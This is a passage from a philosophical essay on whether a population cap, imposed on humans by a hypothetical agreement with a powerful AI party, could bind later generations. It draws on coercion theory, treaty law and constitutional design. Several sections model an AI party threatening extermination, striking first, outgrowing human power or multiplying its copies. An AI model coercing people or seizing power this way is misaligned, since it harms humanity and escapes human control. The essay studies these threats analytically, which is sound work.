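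A cap also addresses only the risk of too many people. Mosquera (2022), in *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations*, points out that freedom to have children can also lead to too few, and that very low fertility would eventually end in extinction. Since most projections show a long decline, later generations may have more trouble with too few births than with too many. They might then resent an agreement that had devoted so much effort to the opposite problem, although it would not have stopped them from having more children.

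### A collective ceiling and a personal quota

The signers could limit the population with a collective ceiling, which restricts the total but leaves open who has the children, or with a personal quota, such as two children for each woman. People born later would experience these two limits very differently.

A quota would apply from the first day. A woman in 2150 who wanted three children could not have them, even if the population was falling, most of her neighbours had one child, and there was room for billions more, so that her third child would take nothing from anyone. Campbell and his co-authors allow for this by saying that having more than two children may be permissible as a privilege, though it is not a right. A quota does treat people alike, and each person knows from youth how many children she may have. But it would not reliably keep the population under a fixed number, because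 it does not control how long people live.

A ceiling restricts nobody until the population reaches it, and then it restricts anyone who wants a child. Whether the woman born in 2470 could have a child might depend on how many children other couples had already had and how many people had died that year. If places went to whoever applied first, a couple with five children might leave another couple with none. It would also be hard to say who was at fault if the population exceeded the limit, because the birth that crossed it would be no different from the million before it, and every large family of the previous century would have contributed. Campbell and his co-authors raise a similar problem about blame, since people have large families for many reasons, including need and excusable ignorance.

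Giving priority to people without children could remove much of the unfairness. In another paper from the volume by Roussos and Bowman, Paul Bou-Habib and Serena Olsaretti argue that everyone has a compelling interest in choosing whether to have at least one child. They assume that after some number of children, having more is no longer as central to a person's life, but they do not say what that number is. In a stable population, about half of each year's babies are girls, so reserving a place for every woman's first child would take about half of the places. The rest could go to second and third children by lottery or waiting list.

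Places could also be bought and sold. Campbell and his co-authors criticise China's one-child policy as coercive and illiberal, and mention tradable entitlements as an alternative. Someone who wanted no children could sell her places to someone who wanted four. The worry is that poor people would sell their places to rich people, but a rule against selling the place for a first child would address the worst of this. Under that rule, the woman born in 2470 could have a child even when the population was at the ceiling, unless a sudden change, such as much longer lives, had left almost no new places. Her complaint would then be about the size of her family, which most people would think much less serious than being unable to have a child.

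The AI party has no obvious interest in which couples fill the places under the cap, just as it has none in which generation does. The agreement could therefore set only the cap and let the people alive at the time decide how to divide the places. They could give priority to the childless, or change the rule if it worked badly, without asking the AI party. A quota written into the agreement would take those decisions away from them, starting centuries before the human population came near the cap.

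## Whether an agreement made under threat obliges the signers' descendants

Even if people shared out the places under a cap fairly, the AI party might have obtained the cap by frightening them. Suppose it told human negotiators that they could have peace and a secure share of resources in return for a population limit of 11 billion. Whether this was a bargain or a surrender depends on what the AI party would have done had they refused and whether it had any right to do that.

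### Offers, threats and baselines

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, both definitions need a baseline to compare the outcome with. The statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what morality requires. A robber who says he will shoot someone unless they hand over their wallet makes a threat on either baseline, because being shot is worse than both what would normally happen to them and what morality requires.

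The baselines can also lead to different conclusions. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave, since he should not beat the man or own him at all. Nozick thought the right baseline is the one the recipient prefers, which makes this a threat.

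If the AI party were already winning a war, a proposal to stop fighting in return for a population cap would improve on what humans could expect (the statistical baseline). But if it had started the war without good cause, it already owed them peace (the moral baseline), and demanding a cap in return would be a threat. The moral baseline seems better for deciding whether consent obliges anyone, because on the statistical baseline, the more reliably the AI party attacked, the more generous its offer of peace would look.

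Using the moral baseline also requires a view on what AI systems are owed. If humans had been about to delete systems that had a right to exist, the AI party might have been defending itself and could fairly have asked for protection against another attempt. It would still have to explain why that protection required a limit on births four centuries later.

Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman argues that an offer is coercive when the person making it has blocked a better option, as when an employer offers someone a badly paid job and prevents them from looking for work elsewhere. An AI party that seized most of the world's energy and then offered humans a share would be doing much the same. Joel Feinberg went further and counted an offer as coercive if refusing it would have unacceptable consequences, even if the person making it had not caused the need. On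 that view, an AI party that offered a cure for ageing in return for a population cap, and would otherwise have left humans alone, might be coercing them. That view seems too broad, since many ordinary sales of medicine would also count as coercion.

Alan Wertheimer's test for coercion requires that the proposal be wrongful and that the victim be entitled to give in. A person may give in to a threat by damaging a car to save their arm, but not by killing someone to save their flowers from being trampled. According to *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also thought that the right baseline for judging a proposal depends on what is at issue. People facing extermination were surely entitled to give in by limiting their own families. It is less clear that they were entitled to limit other people's families permanently if a temporary limit would have satisfied the AI party.

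### Whether a promise made from fear can bind

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that a promise made out of fear is binding where no government exists to cancel it. A prisoner of war whose captor trusts him to pay a ransom must pay, because he has received his life in exchange. A weaker prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one must also keep it, unless a new and just cause of fear arises. Humans and an AI party with no common authority above them would be in the condition Hobbes describes.

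Hobbes seems right that people need a way to make promises to enemies they fear, since a captor who expects no ransom has less reason to take prisoners alive. But his argument is weaker for binding descendants than for binding signers. He says that a person may lawfully promise from fear whatever he may lawfully do without a promise. The signers could promise to have fewer children because they were already free to do so, but they never had the right to decide how many children other people had.

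Hobbes also thinks nobody can give up the right to resist wounds, chains or imprisonment. If officials came to sterilise the woman born in 2470, she could resist them without breaking any valid promise, whatever her ancestors had signed. Locke thinks no forced promise is binding. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he argues that a man who extorts a promise must release his victim from it, just as a man who takes a horse by force must return it.

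The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel upheld harsh peace treaties for practical reasons. In *Of the Restoration of Peace; and of Embassies*, he argued that strict justice would make peace impossible. One side would have to admit that it was in the wrong, pay for every death and ruined family, and accept punishment. The other side might have to answer for its own excesses. Nobody could calculate all this, so a peace treaty has to be a compromise that settles claims without deciding who was right. Elsewhere in the same book, he made an exception for terms so oppressive that a conquered nation endures them only until it can throw them off.

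Vattel's other rules give the weaker side some protection. He thought a captive king could not bind his nation unless it ratified what he had signed. Francis I of France was a prisoner of the emperor Charles V when he signed away Burgundy in 1526, and he repudiated the treaty once he was free. Human leaders who signed while the AI party controlled their electricity and communications would be in much the same position.

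He also held that a ruler may give up individuals' property to get peace, but that the state must compensate them. By that reasoning, couples refused a child might have a claim on their own government. He interpreted ambiguous terms against the side that had dictated them, so emulated people would not count towards the limit if the AI party had dictated an agreement that did not mention them.

Vattel wrote when states could lawfully go to war over their claims. Article 52 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) voids a treaty that a state obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. Lawful force, such as self-defence against an aggressor, does not void the resulting treaty. Some developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too, but the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration.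 Under this rule, a population cap obtained by threatening invasion would be void, but one obtained by threatening to withhold medicines probably would not.

The rule that voids coerced treaties could apply to an AI party only by analogy, and it has a drawback. A victim of aggression may need to make concessions to get peace, but an aggressor who knows they will be void has less reason to stop. Any treaty in which Ukraine gave up territory to Russia would have this problem. States accept the drawback partly because other states can refuse to recognise an aggressor's gains. If the AI party faced all of humanity, there would be no outsiders to do that, and the signers might have nothing better to rely on than each side's willingness to keep its word.

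### What descendants inherit from a forced promise

If a people lasts through many generations, as Thompson thinks, its later members should inherit its promises along with any defects in them. If the signers could have disowned the cap because the AI party had extorted it, their descendants presumably could too. Similarly, several countries have returned paintings to the heirs of Jewish owners who sold them under Nazi pressure, although nobody had threatened the heirs.

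Locke held that the descendants of a conquered people may throw off a government imposed by force unless they have freely consented to it. In his view, even a conqueror who fought a just war gains no authority over the children of the defeated, because a father cannot forfeit their freedom. So if humans had started an unjust war and lost it, the AI party would still have no right over later births. It could claim damages, but Locke thought the losses of war seldom exceeded a year or two of a country's produce, and that even five years' produce was worth far less than permanent possession of the land. A permanent population cap would likewise be out of proportion to a limited injury.

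Vattel was more willing to treat silence as consent. He held that if a nation had kept no regular way to consent expressly, its silence ratified its king's concessions. The French had let their national assembly, the Estates General, fall into disuse, and Vattel would not let them plead that they had done so only from fear, because other states would then have nobody to make peace with. Modern treaty law is stricter. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knowingly goes along with a treaty loses the right to raise some objections, such as fraud, but can still object that the other side used unlawful force. The International Law Commission, which drafted these rules, wanted a state to be able to decide on equal terms, once free of the threat, whether to keep the arrangement.

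The dispute over the Black Hills of South Dakota shows how long people can refuse to accept an agreement made under threat. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the hills to the Sioux and required three-quarters of their adult men to sign any sale. In 1876 Congress cut off the Sioux's rations until they gave up the hills, and only about a tenth of the men signed. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, but the Sioux have refused the money because taking it would mean accepting the sale.

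Later humans could freely consent to a cap that was forced on their ancestors if they had a real chance to refuse it. Suppose that in 2300 the AI party made clear that it would stop sharing its inventions if humans repealed the cap, but would not attack. A vote to keep the cap would then be real consent by the people who voted for it. If repeal would restart the war, the vote would be coerced, as the original signature was, no matter how many centuries had passed.

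Innocent people who have built their lives on an old injustice can also gain a claim to keep what they have. Mexico gave up California in 1848, while American troops occupied its capital, but hardly anyone thinks the millions who live there now should leave. An AI party that had filled a desert with solar plants could make a similar argument for keeping the desert. That argument would be harder to make for the population cap, because allowing more births would not force anyone from their home.

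### What the AI party could claim in return

Suppose instead that the AI party threatened nobody. In return for the cap, it dismantled half its chips, gave humans machinery they still use, and kept its promises for four centuries. If humans repealed the cap in 2490, the AI party would have received much less than it expected for these sacrifices. Hobbes says that whoever performs first in a contract is owed what the other side promised, and many legal systems protect people who reasonably rely on a promise.

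But the woman born in 2470 promised nothing. The AI party's complaint is mainly against the signers, who are dead. It relied on what they told it about how later humans would behave, and it knew when it signed that those humans had not agreed. This puts it in much the same position as the lenders whom Jefferson wanted France to warn.

Later people could give the AI party a claim by their own conduct. If they kept taking the benefits, knowing that the AI party was holding back because it expected them to respect the cap, they would be encouraging it to rely on them. They would then owe it fair warning before they abandoned the cap, the return of whatever they could give back, and perhaps payment for losses it could not reverse. They could meet these obligations in a few decades and would not have to obey the cap for ever.

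The AI party could count keeping the peace as a sacrifice only if it had a right to attack. A man who has refrained for forty years from burning down his neighbour's house has given up nothing he was entitled to. To claim a sacrifice, the AI party would have to show that it gave up things it legitimately held, such as the chips and the machinery.

### Old promises to indigenous peoples

Courts sometimes hold people to promises made long before they were born. In treaties of 1854 and 1855, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. In 1974 a federal judge ruled that the treaties entitled the tribes to up to half of the harvestable fish, and the Supreme Court largely agreed in 1979. As a result, commercial fishermen who had not signed the treaties had to give up part of their catch.

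This seems fair because the settlers' descendants still held the land gained in exchange for the promises, while the tribes could not get it back. Because the settlers' government was stronger and wrote the treaties in its own language, American courts read them as the tribes would have understood them and resolve doubts in the tribes' favour, much as Vattel recommended.

In Canada, the Crown promised in 1850 to pay the Anishinaabe of the upper Great Lakes an annuity that would rise if the land produced enough revenue. It raised the payment to $4 a person in 1875 and left it there for almost 150 years, while mining and logging made others rich. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada found that the Crown had dishonourably broken its promise. The amount might have been defensible when the parties fixed it, but it had become absurd, and the court held the Crown, as the stronger side, responsible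 for failing to revisit it.

The AI party would probably be the stronger side by 2490, so these cases mostly support holding it to its own promises. Locke likewise thought that a conqueror who grants land to a man and his heirs for ever may not take it back when he pleases, because otherwise the promises of powerful people would mean nothing. The cases give much less support to holding the weaker side's descendants to what their ancestors conceded. Courts have often enforced such concessions too, but many people regard that as part of the injustice.

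The comparison would be reversed if humans had been stronger at the signing. Early AI systems might have given up weapons or the means of copying themselves because humans could still switch them off. Those systems would then resemble the tribes, and humans who had inherited the benefits would have a much stronger duty to honour what their ancestors promised in return. Even so, a duty to pay or to leave someone's fishing grounds alone is easier to inherit than a duty not to have a child.

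### Many small trades and one large promise

People who are unsure what AI systems are owed may still want to know what would make both sides keep their word. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They start from a world in which AI systems have no rights and their owners may delete them. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, with these payoffs in arbitrary units:

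| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

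Humans and AI cannot secure peace by signing a contract not to fight, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose enforceable everyday trades, such as computing power in return for a vaccine. In their model, each trade gives each side 3 units of value, and trading continues until one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 units, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack.

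That total gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. With their payoffs, each trade must be worth at least 99.94% as much as the one before. Sides that trade every day can therefore discount the future by nearly 20% a year, while sides that trade once a year can discount it by only 0.06%. The argument thus depends heavily on frequent trade.

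Even then, trade does not guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking first. The argument also depends on humans having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AI systems were better at everything, just as a lawyer who is quick at tax returns may still pay an accountant to do them to free her time for better-paid work.

This model gives little support to a permanent population cap. The cap would be part of a single large promise, of the kind Salib and Goldstein think nobody could enforce. Someone cheated in a small trade loses a little and can stop trading, whereas people who accepted the cap in return for peace might lose everything if the peace failed. Both sides also agree to each trade when they make it, but people living under a cap signed centuries earlier never agreed to it.

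A population cap by itself restricts humans for the benefit of AI systems, whereas trade makes both sides richer. Salib and Goldstein criticise giving AI systems only a right not to be deleted on similar grounds, because honouring it would burden humans and AI systems would doubt that humans would keep doing so. An AI party that profited from human work might even want more humans. Salib and Goldstein do favour a restriction on AI numbers. They would deny AI systems a right to reproduce, because copies could soon outnumber humans and upset the incentives for peace.

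Defenders of the cap could treat the agreement as a long series of yearly exchanges, in which humans stay under the limit and the AI party keeps the peace and delivers the share. The model supports this version better. But such exchanges work because each side can stop cooperating if the other cheats, and humans would lose that power if machines enforced the cap forever.

### Terms that outlast the balance of power

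Growing AI power makes any lasting agreement harder to reach. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein models two sides dividing a stock of resources. Each side compares its share under a deal with what it could expect from fighting. Because war would destroy part of the stock, some deal is always better for both sides, provided they agree on their chances of winning and trust each other to keep the deal.

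Suppose that humans now have a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. They can expect 56% of the total from fighting (0.7 × 0.8), and the AI party can expect 24%. A deal that gives humans 60% and the AI party 40% leaves both better off than war. If the AI party's chance of winning later rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from fighting and will want at least that much, so humans could keep at most 28%. If humans foresee this, they may prefer to fight while they are ahead, and the AI party may strike first because it expects them to attack.

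Goldstein expects AI power to grow because more data and computing make systems more capable, sometimes suddenly, and because AI systems may improve themselves. Sudden changes in power are especially dangerous because two sides can sometimes adjust a bargain to gradual shifts. Productive trade may give the side gaining power less reason to demand new terms, which fits Salib and Goldstein's case for trade.

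Because the AI party is expected to grow stronger, humans have a reason to seek an agreement early, while they can still get good terms, but those terms are also less likely to last. Hobbes would not release humans from the agreement merely because the AI party had grown stronger as everyone expected, since a fear that did not stop them from promising cannot excuse them from keeping the promise. He would release them if there were signs that the AI party meant to use its new strength against them.

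One of Goldstein's remedies is to cap improvements in AI capabilities. A coexistence agreement that capped only the human population would leave those improvements, the main source of the problem, unchecked. It might also make the problem worse if population size still mattered in a conflict. The woman born in 2470 could then be keeping her ancestors' promise to an AI that was strong enough to break its own.

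## How review, expiry and exit would change the limit's authority

The signers cannot know how strong the AI party will be in 2490, or how long people will live by then, so they could let later generations revise the cap. That would weaken the dead-hand objection, since a rule that living people could change but don't is partly their own. But the power to revise may be too hard to use to be worth much, and the AI party may also have to consent, because the agreement has two sides.

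### Four ways to write the clause

The signers could forbid any change to the cap, allow change by a large majority, or schedule regular reviews. They could also add a sunset clause, which would end the cap on a fixed date unless people renewed it.

| Design | If later people do nothing | What opponents of the cap must do |
|---|---|---|
| No amendment | The cap continues | Break the agreement |
| Amendment by a large majority | The cap continues | Force a vote and win it by, say, two-thirds |
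| Automatic expiry | The cap ends | Prevent renewal |
| Review at fixed intervals | The cap continues | Win a vote that the agreement itself schedules |

A ban on all amendment is the hardest to defend. Tremmel reports that no country has ever made its whole constitution unchangeable, although 28% of the 735 constitutions that the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined made at least one clause unamendable. People sometimes defend such clauses by saying that a later generation can always remove them by revolution. Tremmel calls this the most cynical argument, because people die in revolutions. Far more people might die in a revolution against an AI party.

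The law professor Richard Albert compares constitutions to handcuffs in a 2017 essay in the Intergenerational Justice Review. All constitutions restrain citizens, but most leave them the key, the power to amend. Albert sets out a scale of five steps, starting with an ordinary law that a bare majority can repeal. The first four steps all allow lawful change, while the fifth is a clause that nobody may lawfully change, even unanimously.

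Albert describes how unamendable clauses can be used to reconcile factions that have been at war, by granting amnesty for all past wrongs. A coexistence agreement might serve a similar purpose, but its population cap would continue to bind people born later, whereas an amnesty covers only past acts.

Albert instead proposes barring amendment for about a generation, so that a new rule can become established, and then requiring an especially large majority in at least two successive votes. This would work quite well for a cap of 11 billion, because the ban would protect the peace in its most fragile years and end long before the limit restricted anyone. A cap of 9 billion might restrict the signers' own children while the ban was still in force.

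Requiring a large majority for repeal can keep a clause in force even when most voters oppose it. Tremmel imagines a clause that voters can remove only with 75% of the vote, while opposition to it stays between 67% and 74% for a hundred years. The clause survives, but nobody could say that the people accept it.

Some theorists defend high thresholds by comparing a constitution to a promise made while sober. The political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy gives the example of a man who hands his phone to a friend before an evening's drinking so that he can't ring his ex-wife. If the friend later refuses to return it, the man has little reason to complain, because he was thinking more clearly when he handed it over. A constitution might deserve similar respect if citizens adopted it after long and careful deliberation and elected politicians later wanted to evade it.

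González-Ricoy thinks the comparison falls short because later citizens took no part in the original deliberation, however good it was. The comparison suits the population cap even less, because signers who feared extermination would hardly have been in a better state to decide than their descendants four centuries later.

### Expiry or review

González-Ricoy argues against sunset clauses for three reasons, though he shows their appeal with the example of a constitutional limit on greenhouse gas emissions that lapses after 30 years because its drafters suspect that new technology will make it unnecessary. A sunset clause would seem to suit a numerical population limit too, because its signers would have similar doubts about their figure.

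One reason is that some policies work only if people expect them to last. Citizens are less willing to make sacrifices now for benefits decades away if they think a later government will abandon the policy. Another is that the dead also impose the expiry date, which forces people to reopen a rule that may be working well, at a time they did not choose. His last reason is that a scheduled debate may attract less thought and participation than one citizens have demanded.

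The worry about expectations applies strongly to the peace, because neither side could rely on a peace that kept expiring. It applies much less to the exact size of the cap. The worry about scheduled debates seems right for the first few centuries. With the population far below 11 billion in 2150, few voters would care about a renewal, and a small, well-organised group might decide it.

González-Ricoy is more favourable to regular constitutional conventions, provided the old text stays in force unless a proposed change wins approval under demanding conditions. Citizens chosen by lot, rather than members of parliament, might draft the proposal with expert advice, with some seats reserved for minorities. The country might hold a paid holiday for discussion, then a referendum with a minimum turnout. If everyone lived through at least one such convention, nobody could say the founders had simply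 imposed their will.

Tremmel proposes something more modest, a reform commission every 25 years. That is roughly the time it takes for new voters to outnumber the surviving founders. The commission would sit for no more than a year and suggest changes to single clauses, so a country would never be without a constitution. Its proposals would go through the ordinary amendment procedure. This is a weakness, since the 74% who opposed the clause in Tremmel's example would lose again after every commission.

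The timing of reviews matters more for a limit on births than for most rules. If reviews fell in 2489 and 2514, the woman born in 2470 would be 19 at the first and 44 at the second. She would have had a vote, but the second review would probably come too late for her to have a child. Reviews every ten years would serve her better.

The agreement could also require a review when the population reaches a set size. If the population were growing by half a percent a year, a review at 9.9 billion, or 90% of the cap, would come about 21 years before the cap restricted anyone. The people debating the restriction would then expect it to affect them or their children.

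### The record of written constitutions

Fourteen American states regularly ask their voters whether to call a constitutional convention. According to Tremmel, eight of them do so every 20 years, one every 16, four every 10 and one every 9. By a count published in 1970, states with such a rule had put the question to voters 72 times. Voters said yes 29 times, but only 21 conventions met, because the sitting government or legislature obstructed the other eight.

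In the 43 refusals, voters got a choice and used it, so these were not failures. New York's voters, for example, turned down a convention in 2017 by more than four to one. The eight obstructed conventions are more worrying, because legislatures had to pass laws to fund a convention and arrange the election of its delegates, and some evidently did not want to. A review of the cap should therefore not depend on money or permission from anyone who benefits from the existing limit, least of all the AI party.

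The best evidence on how long constitutions last comes from *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), which aims to cover every constitution of every independent state since 1789. It counts a change as an amendment if its makers followed the existing amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. Of the 792 constitutional systems it identified, 518 had been replaced by 2006, 82 had been suspended, and 192 were still in force.

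They then used a survival model, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The model estimates the risk that a constitution will end at a given age if it has lasted that long, which Elkins (2009) calls the hazard in *are constitutions like marriage*. More than half of constitutions do not last 20 years. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years, which happens to be Jefferson's figure.

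Their explanation is that leaders sometimes want more power than the constitution gives them, especially in a war or other crisis. If the text is easy to amend, a leader has less reason to throw it out. Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions with flexible amendment rules tend to last longer. So do inclusive ones, which involve more of a country's social and political groups. Tremmel cites their estimate of a 69-year lifespan for the most inclusive constitutions and 14 years for the least inclusive.

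In The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton credit easy amendment for the survival of Norway's constitution, which was then 200 years old. Only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had reached 100. Norwegians have amended theirs about 200 times, by Tremmel's count. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of a parliament elected after it was proposed, so voters have a chance to intervene before it passes.

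This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that flexibility alone makes a constitution last. The United States constitution is even older and is notoriously hard to amend. The counting method may also explain part of the result, because when a country completely rewrites its constitution by amendment, as South Korea has done several times, the new text still counts as the same constitution.

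Few constitutions last anywhere near as long as a permanent cap would have to. If half end within 19 years and the risk stays constant with age, about 3.6% end each year and only about one in two million lasts four centuries. The risk probably falls as constitutions age, so that figure is too pessimistic, but people have been quick to discard rules that no longer suited them. If machines kept enforcing the cap, people could not discard it in the same way. A workable power to revise therefore matters more for the cap than for an ordinary constitution.

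### When the other side must agree

A people can amend its own constitution alone, but not a treaty. Article 54 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows parties to end a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if they all consent. By analogy, humans and the AI could lift even a "permanent" cap whenever both wanted to, and permanence would only stop either side from lifting it alone.

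The drafters would have to say who could consent for humans. If 180 governments had signed and each counted as a separate party, any one of them could keep the cap in force for everyone. Treating humanity as a single party with its own voting rule would be better.

If the agreement had no exit clause, Article 56 would probably prevent humans from leaving it. The article rules out withdrawal from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The International Law Commission, which drafted the rule, gave peace treaties as an example of treaties that a party may not leave at will. When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN's Human Rights Committee said that the treaty had no exit clause and that its nature did not imply a right to withdraw.

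Article 62 also allows exit after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Much longer lives might seem to qualify, because they would sharply reduce the number of births a cap allowed.

But signers who had read about ageing research could hardly say that they had not foreseen longer lives. The more carefully they thought about the future, the fewer changes their descendants could call unforeseen. Courts are also reluctant to accept this plea. In the dispute over the Danube dams, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument from political and economic change and new environmental knowledge, partly because the treaty already contained clauses for adjusting the project. A review clause might weaken a later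 plea under Article 62 in the same way, but it would give people a more dependable way to seek changes to the limit.

### Exit rights and commitment

The value of an exit clause depends partly on how it affects everyone's willingness to join and comply. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a different kind of limit, on the computing power that states may use to train AI, and reasons that states want a plausible way out in case they change their minds about the risks and benefits. Without one, they may refuse to join, or join and then cheat.

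An exit clause also gives states an easier way to abandon their commitments. The United States used one in 2002 to leave a treaty with Russia that limited missile defences. North Korea used another to leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and many governments still do not accept its withdrawal as valid. Both treaties allowed withdrawal only if "extraordinary events" had endangered a country's supreme interests, but they let each country judge for itself whether this had happened.

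Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave sooner with four months' notice. Finke includes this early exit mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed.

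The four months are based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading data centre, which would give the other parties time to respond. Human numbers grow far more slowly. If humans left the agreement at 11 billion and grew by half a percent a year, they would take about 19 years to reach 12.1 billion, and the youngest of them would still be infants. The AI party would therefore see any danger decades ahead, whereas an AI party that left could multiply its chips or copies much faster. Equal notice periods would protect the AI party far better than humans, so a fair agreement might let humans leave at short notice but require long notice from the AI party.

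### Whether later humans could use the right

A right to leave the agreement has no value if the AI party would destroy those who used it. For example, humans in 2490 might follow the proper procedure for voting and giving notice, only for the AI party to threaten them with extermination.

The exit clause would be more useful if it stated what humans would keep after leaving. They might lose whatever the AI party had given in return for the cap, such as extra energy or medicines, but still have peace and a basic share of resources. An AI party that wanted the cap only for convenience could accept these terms, but one that feared a larger human population might not. In that case, it would be more honest to call the cap a condition of survival than to pretend people were free to leave.

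Scheduled reviews face a related difficulty, because a stronger party can refuse new terms. If the old cap continues when talks fail, the AI party can keep it by doing nothing. The signers could instead have the limit rise by, say, 5% after a failed review unless the AI party persuaded an independent panel that the increase would endanger it. The AI party would then have to justify keeping the cap, but only if it was willing to respect the panel or something could compel it to.

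Reopening the agreement is also risky for humans. In Goldstein's model of bargaining, the side that has grown stronger wants better terms, so a review meant to raise the cap might end with a smaller human share. Humans who expected to become weaker would do better to leave the population limit open to review but make the guarantees of peace and resources much harder to change. The AI party could reasonably ask for something in return.

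### Which mistakes people could correct

People can raise a cap that proves too low and let the population grow, but they cannot undo the births that follow if the cap is too high or there is none. This gives cautious signers a reason to start with a limit and relax it later.

Suppose people raised the cap from 11 to 13 billion, filled it, and then found that they had made a mistake. The only decent way to return to 11 billion would be to have fewer children. If people lived 73 years and were spread evenly across all ages, halving births would bring the population back to 11 billion in about 22 years. If they lived 800 years, deaths would be so rare that even stopping births entirely would take more than 120 years. In both cases, the burden would fall on the young. Raising the limit in small steps would be safer.

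The same problem counts against automatic expiry. If the cap lapsed at 11 billion and it took ten years to agree on a new one, growth of half a percent a year would add about 560 million people. They would have every right to live, so nobody could simply restore the old figure. If the AI party's matching limit also lapsed, the AI party might make far more copies in that time. Deleting those copies could be a grave wrong if they had moral status. A limit that stays in force during a review avoids both problems.

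The case for starting low is weaker if we consider individuals, however. If parliaments raised the cap in 2530, the population could recover within decades, but a woman born in 2470 whom the cap had kept from having children would be 60. Her childlessness would be as irreversible as a birth. This is a strong reason to hold reviews before the limit restricts anyone, and to reserve places for first children until those reviews are complete.

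War could be the least reversible mistake. If refusing a cap would really lead to extermination, accepting one keeps more choices open, provided that later people can revise it. A permanent cap would avoid extermination, but it would also be irreversible.

### A renewable cap under the three views

People who think that no generation may bind the next would reject a permanent cap. Jefferson would still object to a reviewable cap that continued by default, because its opponents would have to get it repealed. Reviews would address some of his complaints about repeal, because the question would reach voters even if factions in the legislature wanted to avoid it. They would not satisfy Otsuka, who requires each person's consent. Those who care mainly about majority rule would be satisfied if a majority could actually change the cap, but not if changing it required 75% of the vote or the AI party's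 permission.

On the view that a people inherits its commitments, reviews strengthen the cap. Each time people freely decided to keep it, they would add their own promise to the one they had inherited. A permanent cap would gain no such promises, and its claim on later people would weaken as the original agreement aged. Reviews would also mean that the AI party could not complain of a broken promise if humans used one to change or end the cap, because humans never promised not to.

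For those who judge the cap by its fairness, a vote to renew it is evidence that it is fair, but not proof. People who did not know when they would live would want reviews, since nobody can choose a fair number centuries ahead. But voters at a review know which generation they belong to. In a population of constant size where everyone lived to 80, adults under 50 would make up about half of all adults. If everyone lived to 800, they would make up about 4%. The other 96% could vote at every review for centuries to renew a cap that left the young almost no chance of having children. On this view, a reviewable cap would also need to protect groups too small to win the vote, for example by guaranteeing a place for a first child.
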